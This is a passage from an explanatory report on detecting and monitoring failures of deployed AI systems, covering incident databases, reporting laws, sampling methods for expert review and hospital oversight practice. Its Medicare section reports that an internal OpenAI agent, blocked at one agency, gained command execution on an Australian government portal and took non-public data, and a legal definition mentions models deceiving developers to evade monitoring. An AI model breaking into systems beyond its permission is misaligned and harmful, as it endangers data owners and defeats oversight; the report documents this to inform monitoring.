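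The selection could bias the result in either direction. A fault that sets off an alarm and lasts ten minutes seldom ends up in court, so the sample may contain too many silent failures. But it also leaves out every silent failure that nobody has discovered. The study shows that silent failures occur in many kinds of system, but not how common they are.

### What the law requires companies to report

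Mandatory reports can avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on a journalist's interest. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) distinguishes reporting systems by features including who reports, what kinds of incident count, and whether harm must already have occurred. These choices largely determine which failures a regulator will hear about.

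| Rule | Who must report | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US crash-reporting order | Makers and operators of automated vehicles | Certain crashes in which the automated system was on at the time or shortly before | Five days for the most serious |
| US medical-device rules | Mainly manufacturers | A death or serious injury that a device may have contributed to, or a malfunction likely to cause one if it recurred | Usually 30 days |
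| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
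| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of such models | The same kind of incident | 72 hours |

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, first issued the crash-reporting order in 2021. It covers self-driving cars and some systems that assist a human driver. The company only has to determine whether the software was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash, not whether it caused the crash. It therefore doesn't have to recognise the crash as an AI failure, which is one of the hardest steps in detection. But a company can only report crashes it knows about, and one whose cars transmit data automatically will learn of more crashes than one that waits for customers to call. The order also doesn't cover dangerous manoeuvres that end without a collision.

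Medical-device reports require more judgement. If a program overlooks a tumour on a scan and a doctor finds it a year later, someone has to check the old scan, realise that the program missed the tumour and connect the delay to the patient's injury. The hospital may instead record a late diagnosis and never tell the manufacturer.

Even the reports that reach the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, may not show whether AI was at fault. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) reviewed 429 reports about devices that use AI. They judged that AI might have contributed to the problem in 108 (25.2%), and another 148 (34.5%) contained too little information to tell, so the share involving AI could be as high as 60%. The reporting form was designed for devices in general, and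 a report that a scanner "gave a wrong result" doesn't show whether the cause was the model, the image or the operator.

The EU's rule is the broadest of the five and the only one that could readily cover a loan refusal. For example, a high-risk credit model that illegally refused women more often than men could breach laws that protect fundamental rights. But the provider would have to discover the discrimination before reporting it, and a refusal that was merely inaccurate would probably not have to be reported. The duty to report, like the right to an explanation, depends on when the rules for high-risk systems apply. Mengesha and colleagues add that the reports go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them.

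The two state laws are much narrower. New York has adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident, which Sidhu and colleagues set out. It covers four events:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
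- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A wrongful loan refusal fits none of these. The bank's credit model is unlikely to be a frontier model, and the laws would not cover the refusal even if it were. California's threshold for catastrophic risk is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. In the earlier lending example, the bank could have wrongly refused at most 4,000 people. If each lost $10,000, the total would be $40 million, or 4% of the financial threshold. Even a loss above the threshold would not be enough on its own, because the law limits catastrophic risk to particular dangers, such as help with making biological weapons.

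Legislators deliberately kept these laws narrow, writing them for disasters involving the most powerful models. Most everyday decisions therefore fall outside any duty to report AI incidents. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found no such duty outside the EU, California and New York, although vehicles and medical devices had their own rules.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an AI agent at OpenAI broke into an Australian government website, and the government did not learn of it until September. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. After failing to get restricted data from one agency, the agent turned to a site that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It found a way to run commands on the server and retrieved public and non-public data.

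Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
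| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a security flaw | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

For nearly two-thirds of the 83 days before OpenAI's email, its security team had not yet recorded the incident. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs. No customer was using this agent, so nobody outside the company could have seen its steps and complained. Services Australia had not noticed the intrusion either.

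OpenAI then took another 29 days to notify the agency. It wrote to an inbox for security tips from the public, where the message sat unread for about a day and a half. By mid-August the company could deal with its agent, but only the Australian agency could repair the portal, and anyone else who found the flaw could still exploit it. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports officials' anger at the delay. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal information.

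A legal deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers an incident, so the deadline would not have made OpenAI find the breach sooner. If a 72-hour limit had applied from 12 August, the agency would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. But the breach does not appear to meet the definition of an incident in the Californian and New York laws, since nobody died or was injured, and the published accounts do not describe a theft of model weights or an attempt to deceive OpenAI. According to the OECD's monitor, the Australian government announced in November an AI safety regulator that will require companies to report incidents quickly.

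### Why a count is not a failure rate

More incidents need not mean that a system has become more dangerous. For a chatbot, the number of recorded incidents is roughly

recorded incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms recorded.

Unlike a chatbot's operator, the people who run a public incident database usually don't know how many times a system was used, so they know only the number of reports.

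Suppose one chatbot has 40 recorded incidents in a year over 4 billion conversations, and another has 10 over 100 million. The second looks safer by count, but it has 100 recorded incidents per billion conversations, ten times the rate of the first. Even comparing rates assumes that journalists pay equal attention to both chatbots. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) reports that OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any company registered with the US financial regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. That could be because its products are riskier, but OpenAI also has an enormous number of users and gets a great deal of press coverage.

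Changes over time are hard to interpret for the same reason. Atherton told TIME that the rise in AI incidents partly reflects greater media scrutiny. According to the OECD's monitor, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but this doesn't show that AI has become safer, because the share would also fall if product announcements doubled and harmful events stayed the same.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate the real rate of one serious harm, in which chatbots encourage suicide or self-harm, or fail to discourage it, when American users seek support. They found two matching entries in the AIID for 2024 and 12 for 2025. A language model estimated that the 2024 entries covered two cases of harm and the 2025 entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of that increase came from two entries that described general patterns instead of individual events. In the OECD's data,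 matching entries rose from eight to 77, but after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories, they were left with one event for 2024 and three for 2025.

They then estimated usage by combining OpenAI's figures with estimates of how many Americans used any chatbot. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and had published test results showing how often its models responded badly to difficult conversations of this kind.

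| Estimate for US users | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

By this estimate, harmful responses became much less common per conversation, but their total rose by about two-thirds because usage tripled. The percentage is useful for judging whether the chatbots improved, but the total matters more for planning crisis services.

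The exact figures are unreliable. They are based on the assumption that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. They also extend results from difficult conversations to all conversations about self-harm, which probably makes the harmful share too high in both years. Mengesha and colleagues ran simulations that allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the usage estimates. The rate fell while usage grew in 59% of the simulations, the problem got worse on both measures in 10%, and the trend was unclear in the remaining 32%.

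Vehicles are easier to assess because some companies publish how far their vehicles drive. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, announced that it had passed 100 million driverless miles in July 2025 and 200 million in February 2026. If its total number of crashes had also doubled in that time, its crash rate would have stayed the same. A bank knows how many applications its model has assessed, but to calculate an error rate it would also need to know how many of its refusals were wrong, which no incident database can supply.

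## Monitoring practices for high-stakes use

Incident databases can't show how often a system makes mistakes, so its operator has to check its work directly. Many organisations do some checking, but they don't agree on how to do it. In March 2026 the US standards agency NIST published AI 800-4, in which Rao and colleagues collected experts' views on monitoring. They held three workshops in April and May 2025, attended by about 200 outside experts as well as federal staff, and reviewed 87 papers. They sorted what they found into six kinds of monitoring:

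- Functionality: does the system still work as intended?
- Operations: is the service consistent across its infrastructure?
- Human factors: how do people interact with the system, and are its outputs clear and of high quality?
- Security: is it open to attack or misuse?
- Compliance: does it follow the relevant laws and rules?
- Large-scale impacts: what are its wider effects on people?

A system can pass one of these checks and fail another. For example, the servers behind a lending model could run without interruption for a year while the model rejected creditworthy applicants.

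Workshop participants said they lacked trusted standards for monitoring, correct answers to compare outputs with, and an agreed limit on how far performance could fall before someone had to act. Logs were scattered across machines, and qualified staff were hard to hire. Some problems concerned what happens after an alarm. One participant asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" AI 800-4 records what experts found difficult, mostly with generative AI, but doesn't measure how common each difficulty is.

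Surveys of US hospitals give a better idea of how much monitoring takes place. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Those hospitals described their checks as follows.

| Check | Done for at least some models | Done for all or most models | Don't know |
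|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% | 18% |

Only about 3% of hospitals said they did no monitoring after launch. The rest said either that they did some or that they didn't know, even though the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology. A nurse at a hospital that didn't know might have trouble finding anyone to tell about a suspected fault.

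The gap between the first two columns explains why accounts of hospital monitoring can seem to conflict. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* states that only 58.1% of hospitals monitored their models in 2024, which matches the share that monitored all or most of their models. It adds that most of these hospitals had no continuous drift detection. Practice seems to be improving, since the share of hospitals that checked all or most models for bias rose from 44% in 2023 to 57% in 2024.

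*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* reports on a survey that asked what proportion of models a hospital had evaluated on its own data. A hospital that checked every model once could give the same answer about accuracy as one that checked them every month. The answers are also self-reported, and only about half of the hospitals responded.

### A silent trial before use

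In a silent trial, a model scores real cases as they arrive, but staff don't see the scores. Two of the studies of Epic's sepsis model worked this way. Because the scores can't influence treatment, the trial avoids the distortion that comes from acting on predictions. Patients receive their usual care, so they lose nothing unless the model would have flagged something that the staff missed.

Before the trial, the hospital should write down the model version, the alert threshold, the definition of the illness and how early a warning must come. Otherwise it could afterwards choose whichever definition gives the best result, and the sepsis studies found that this choice can change the result greatly.

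The length of the trial depends on how common the illness is. If 1.8% of visits involve sepsis, as at MetroHealth, a hospital needs about 5,600 visits to observe 100 cases. If the model flags 60 of those 100, the margin of error on that 60% is still about ten percentage points either way. The hospital can also use the trial to count how many alerts each shift would receive and check whether it has enough nurses to answer them.

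A silent trial can't show how people will respond to the model, and it doesn't solve a lender's problem of selective labels. Good results also may not last once the model is live, as Amsterdam found with its welfare model. An operator would therefore do well to follow the silent trial with a limited launch, for example in one ward or branch, and keep a similar one without the model for comparison.

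### How many random cases to review

Once the system is in use, the operator can draw cases at random and have experts check them. If a share p of all cases is wrong, the chance of finding at least one error in n random cases is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance, n must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

| Share of cases that are wrong | Cases to review for a 95% chance of at least one error |
|---|---|
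| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Dividing 3 by the error rate gives a rough estimate of how many decisions to review. This number barely depends on how many decisions the operator makes, as long as the sample is a small part of the total. A bank with 10 million applications needs to review about as many as a bank with 100,000.

If reviewers find no errors in 299 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%. Estimating the error rate precisely takes more cases than finding a single error. If reviewers find 3 errors in 300 cases, the best estimate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%.

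These numbers also hold only if reviewers recognise every error they see. If they recognise only 80%, they need 373 cases instead of 299. Reviewers should probably judge each case before they see the model's output, since clinicians and recruiters in the experiments tended to accept the advice they were given.

The sample must include both refusals and approvals, or both flagged and unflagged patients, because each group can contain a different kind of error. A hospital that reviews only its sepsis alerts will find false alarms but not missed cases. When one group is small, the operator can sample it separately and then weight the results.

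Suppose an insurer approves 92,000 requests in a month and denies 8,000. Doctors review 300 of each and find 3 wrong approvals (1%) and 30 wrong denials (10%). The insurer can estimate that it made 920 wrong approvals and 800 wrong denials, so about 1.7% of its decisions were wrong. Combining the samples would give 33 errors in 600 cases, or 5.5%, which is too high because denials make up half of the sample but only 8% of the decisions. If the insurer had instead drawn 600 cases from all its decisions, it would have reviewed only about 48 denials.

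Reviewers can tell whether a treatment met the insurer's criteria or whether a bank recorded an applicant's income correctly, but not whether a refused applicant would have repaid. A bank can learn that only by approving some applicants at random.

### Why complaints can't replace random review

Reviewing the cases that people complain about is cheaper than reviewing a sample of all cases, and a larger share of those cases will contain errors. But an operator that reviews only complaints can't find a fault that nobody complains about.

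Suppose an agency makes 10,000 benefit decisions. One fault causes the system to misread 100 people's documents and reject their claims, and 20 of them complain. A second fault underpays 400 people slightly, and none of them notices. Another 30 people complain about decisions that were correct. If the agency carefully reviews all 50 complaints, it will find 20 errors, all from the first fault. A random sample of 299 decisions would contain about 3 errors from the first fault and 12 from the second, and would almost certainly include at least one from the second.

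The complaints would also overstate the error rate. Of the people who complained, 40% had received a wrong decision, compared with 5% of everyone the agency assessed. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) therefore uses incident reports to classify the causes of failures but not to calculate failure rates.

Complaints are still necessary for detecting rare faults. If an error affects one person in 10,000, a random sample of 299 has only a 3% chance of including it. A victim who notices the error can report it the same day. The operator should use both random samples and complaints but keep their results separate.

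### Outcomes with dates, and results for each group

When outcomes arrive late, every figure should state when the cases began and how long they were followed. "A default rate of 2%" could mean that 2% of last year's borrowers defaulted within 12 months, or that 2% of all current borrowers have defaulted so far, including people who took out a loan last week. The second figure will look better whenever the bank lends more, because new borrowers have had little time to default.

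A bank can get an earlier warning by comparing loans of the same age. Suppose it makes 20,000 loans every January. Three months later, 120 of this year's borrowers have defaulted, compared with 60 of last year's at the same point. The bank doesn't yet know how many will default within a year, but it has a reason to investigate nine months before it finds out.

Overall figures can also hide a failure that affects one group. Suppose a hospital requires at least 75% of a model's alerts to be correct, and 800 of 1,000 are, so the model passes. If 747 of the 900 alerts for one group are correct (83%) but only 53 of the 100 for another (53%), the model's alerts are much less reliable for the smaller group.

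Feng and colleagues consider this problem in their study of readmission predictions. A hospital can set a minimum for the model's average performance or, more strictly, for its performance in each group. The stricter rule is more sensitive, but the hospital may have to collect more data to choose the minimums, which could delay the launch. As with drift tests, more comparisons also mean more false alarms. If a hospital tests 20 groups and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one is 64%, assuming the tests are independent. Testing each group at 0.25% would reduce this to about 5%, but would slow detection. It makes sense to choose a few groups in advance, based on who is most likely to be harmed.

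### Overrides, appeals and cases with known answers

Operators can learn from every disagreement between a person and the system if someone records it. A useful record includes the system's output and version, the final decision, the reason for the change and, once known, the outcome. When an appeal succeeds, staff should also search for other cases with the same cause, so that a ruling like those against MiDAS also helps the other people affected.

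A low override rate is hard to interpret because it can mean either that the system is usually right or that staff approve whatever it recommends. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that Marcus Schabacker, head of the US patient-safety organisation ECRI, raised this problem at a conference in November 2026. He questioned how much protection a hospital gets from requiring a clinician to look at an X-ray that AI has interpreted. If the clinician only glances at it, the hospital doesn't know how often such reviews catch a serious error.

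A hospital could measure how often clinicians catch the AI's errors by running a practice session that mixes 50 old cases the AI got wrong with others it got right. If clinicians correct 35 of the 50, they catch about 70% of errors, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. They may catch fewer in ordinary work, because people tend to be more careful when they know someone is testing them.

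Cases with known answers can also test the system itself. The operator runs the same set every day and after every change to the system, and investigates any answer that differs. This could quickly expose an error that drift checks miss, such as the swapped incomes described earlier. For a chatbot, the tester has to ask each question repeatedly. If the chatbot gives a dangerous answer 10% of the time, the tester has to ask the question 29 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

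Pan and colleagues argue that evidence about a system's reliability applies only to the configuration that was tested. An operator that changes the model, its instructions, its tools or the workflow around it should record the change and retest whatever it could affect. The change may also come from outside the software. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* points out that a new scanner or scanning protocol can make a model less accurate.

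A fixed set of test cases covers only the mistakes someone has thought of. It also loses its value if developers train the model on those cases or adjust the system until it passes them. Operators can reduce these problems by keeping some cases secret and adding a new one whenever a review, complaint or appeal reveals a new kind of failure.

### Expert review of chatbot conversations

A chatbot that gives medical or legal advice, or talks to people in a crisis, needs the same kind of random review, because users' ratings are a poor guide to whether its answers are correct or harmful. The reviewers should be doctors, lawyers or crisis counsellors, and they should not see the user's rating before judging the answer.

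Reviewers need to read the whole conversation, because the failure may be a question the chatbot didn't ask. For example, its final answer to someone with a headache might seem reasonable on its own, but a doctor reading the full exchange would notice that the chatbot never asked how suddenly the headache started. Two experts should judge some of the same conversations, because if they often disagree, the standard is too vague to produce a reliable error rate.

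Dangerous conversations may be too rare for a simple random sample to include many. Suppose a chatbot has 1 million conversations a month, and 1,000 of them involve a user who is planning suicide. A random sample of 3,000 conversations would include about three of them. The operator could instead use a model to search for such conversations and have counsellors review 299 of those it finds.

The search will miss some. If it finds 800 of the 1,000, the other 200 are scattered among almost a million conversations, and counsellors would have to read about 15,000 of those at random for a 95% chance of seeing even one. The operator can reduce this reading by lowering the search model's threshold and sampling separately from the borderline cases. Reporting the error rate among the 800 as the rate for everyone in crisis would still be wrong, because both the search and the chatbot may miss people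 who express themselves indirectly.

Reviewing a sample of conversations a week later can improve the chatbot, but it can't help a user who is in immediate danger. A service that expects such users also needs a way to direct them to human help during the conversation.

### Who can stop the system

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides human oversight into at least three layers. In the real-time layer, someone such as a radiologist corrects a single output before it does harm. In the systemic layer, specialists look at results across many cases and may retrain or redesign the system. In the compliance layer, someone enforces laws and contracts.

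A radiologist can't do the specialists' job because clinicians see a system's alerts one patient at a time, as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight can create an illusion of control if people are responsible for preventing harm but have no power to prevent it.

Every system needs a named owner with the authority to act. In Chang and colleagues' survey, 74% of hospitals said that several bodies or people were accountable for evaluating predictive AI. Sharing accountability may bring in more expertise, but each party may also assume that another will act. Schabacker advised hospitals to decide who has authority before introducing a tool. Health Data Management explains that this authority covers three separate decisions: overriding an output immediately, suspending the tool across a unit, and declaring it safe to use again.

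The owner should set thresholds before the results arrive, when nobody yet has a reason to explain away a bad result. For example, a hospital might tolerate an error rate of 1% and review 300 random cases a month. At that rate it would expect three errors a month, but chance will sometimes produce more. If it investigates whenever it finds seven or more, it will have a false alarm in about 3% of months. If the true rate rises to 3%, it will detect the change in the first month about 80% of the time.

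A single error may be enough if it is serious. The table gives a hypothetical plan for a hospital.

| Finding | Action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| One output that put a patient in danger | Override it, and look for similar cases the same day | The clinician, then the safety officer |
| Seven or more errors in 300 random cases | Investigate within a week | The system's named owner |
| One group below its minimum in two reviews running | Suspend the system for that group | The medical director |
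| The developer reports a repair | Rerun the known cases and a short silent trial before restarting | Someone who did not make the repair |

Suspending a system is practical only if the hospital can work without it. Staff need to remember how to do the task themselves, and the operator should keep the previous version in case it can switch back to that version instead. The older version may have its own faults, as the one OpenAI restored after its GPT-4o update reportedly did. Suspension can also do harm, since a sepsis model with many false alarms may still find some patients whom doctors would have missed. The hospital should compare the model with the care it can provide without it.

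### Correcting past decisions

Repairing the system does not help people it has already harmed. The operator has to find them, and can do so only if it has kept the inputs, output and system version for each case. It can then run the corrected system on the old cases and have staff examine every decision that changes.

Suppose a bank discovers that its model misread self-employed applicants' incomes for six months. It reruns 10,000 applications and finds that 300 applicants it refused would now be approved. The bank could write to all 300, explain the mistake and offer a new assessment. If it waited for appeals instead and only 2% of the 300 appealed, it would help six people.

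Replacing a wrong decision may not undo its harm. Someone refused a loan may have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate, and a patient denied rehabilitation can't get back the time when it was needed. The operator may owe compensation, and if it passed the wrong result to a credit bureau or another agency, it should correct that record too. Some wrong decisions favour the person affected. An agency that overpaid people through its own fault should consider whether it is fair to demand the money back, especially if they had no way of knowing they were overpaid.

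### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act makes several of these practices mandatory for high-risk systems. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system according to its instructions, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Article 72 requires providers, usually the developers, to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime.

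The six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for some uses. A bank that evaluates its loans after 12 months would have to keep its logs longer to connect a default with the output that led to the loan.

The proposal to postpone the rules on high-risk systems, mentioned earlier in connection with the right to an explanation, became law in July 2026. The European Union's amendments set the following dates.

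| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Article 26 for uses such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 26 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Guidance on monitoring plans under Article 72 | Due by 2 September 2027 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | Must comply by 2 August 2030 |

Article 72 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable*. But the rules that define a high-risk system do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so it is hard to see how an authority could enforce the monitoring duty before then. The amendments also dropped a binding template for monitoring plans. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains that providers still need a plan, but the European Commission will issue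 only guidance on its contents.

These rules will not cover many existing systems. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly or if it is intended for public authorities. A bank could therefore keep using an old credit model without meeting the new duties, and would have a reason not to redesign the model even if monitoring showed that a redesign was needed.

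In the United States, the FDA is still working out how to assess AI medical devices in routine use. Manufacturers must report injuries and malfunctions, but these reports don't measure how accurate a device is. Health Data Management reports that the FDA has asked organisations how they evaluate devices after deployment, and has given ECRI a contract to help develop a method for tracking the devices' performance across hospitals and over time. When Schabacker announced the contract in November 2026, ECRI was still looking for hospitals to take part, and he gave no timetable.

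### Cost, privacy and too many alarms

Expert review is expensive. If a doctor needs 20 minutes per case, reviewing 300 cases takes 100 hours, and reviewing the 3,000 needed to find a one-in-a-thousand error takes 1,000. Participants in the NIST workshops warned that organisations may avoid monitoring because of its cost.

This is a weak excuse for a large operator, because the sample does not have to grow with the number of decisions. An insurer that makes 100,000 decisions a month would check 0.3% of them. A small hospital has a better excuse, since it needs nearly as many reviews but has far fewer patients and staff. Chang and colleagues found that small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to evaluate their models. These hospitals could pool their cases with similar hospitals or ask the developer to pay. Each would still need some checks of its own, because a good average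 across the pool could hide one hospital where the model does badly. Results for Epic's sepsis model, for example, varied widely between hospitals.

Privacy is a more serious objection, especially for chatbots, because people may confide things they would not want a stranger to read. Reviewing a random sample exposes far fewer conversations than reading them all. The operator can also remove names, restrict access, tell users that experts may read a sample, and delete the copies afterwards. But a detailed account of someone's illness or divorce can still identify them without their name, so reviewers also need a duty of confidentiality.

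Checking results by group raises a related problem, because the operator may need data on people's ethnicity or health. The AI Act's amendments now allow, but do not require, organisations to use such data to detect and correct bias when this is strictly necessary. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the conditions. For example, organisations may use sensitive data only if synthetic or anonymised data would not be good enough, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias.

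More monitoring can also make people pay less attention. Staff who receive dozens of false alarms may start to ignore all alarms. One workshop participant told Rao and colleagues that users would probably ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. An operator can limit the burden by removing any alarm that would not lead to a decision. Random review also helps because it produces one result a month instead of a stream of alerts and requires no effort from users.

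### The incentive not to look

An operator may prefer not to know about its errors, because once it finds one, it may have to report it, compensate people and explain why it did not act sooner. Some errors, such as an insurer's wrongful denials, also save the operator money. Workshop participants described a lack of incentives to report incidents, and some doubted whether outsiders could trust a company's own compliance checks.

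An operator that publishes its error rate can look worse than a competitor that never measures its own. If one hospital reviews 300 random cases and publishes an error rate of 2%, while another reviews nothing and reports no complaints, the first may seem more dangerous. Regulators could correct this impression by requiring both to publish how many cases they reviewed, even if the number is zero, how they chose them and how many errors they found.

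Operators have some reasons to look for errors. A bank can earn money from good customers it finds among the applicants it refused, and fixing an error early costs less than paying years of refunds. These reasons are weakest when the people harmed cannot leave or do not know they were harmed, as with many benefit claimants. Then someone other than the operator should draw the sample of cases to review, because an operator that chooses its own sample can avoid the cases most likely to contain errors.
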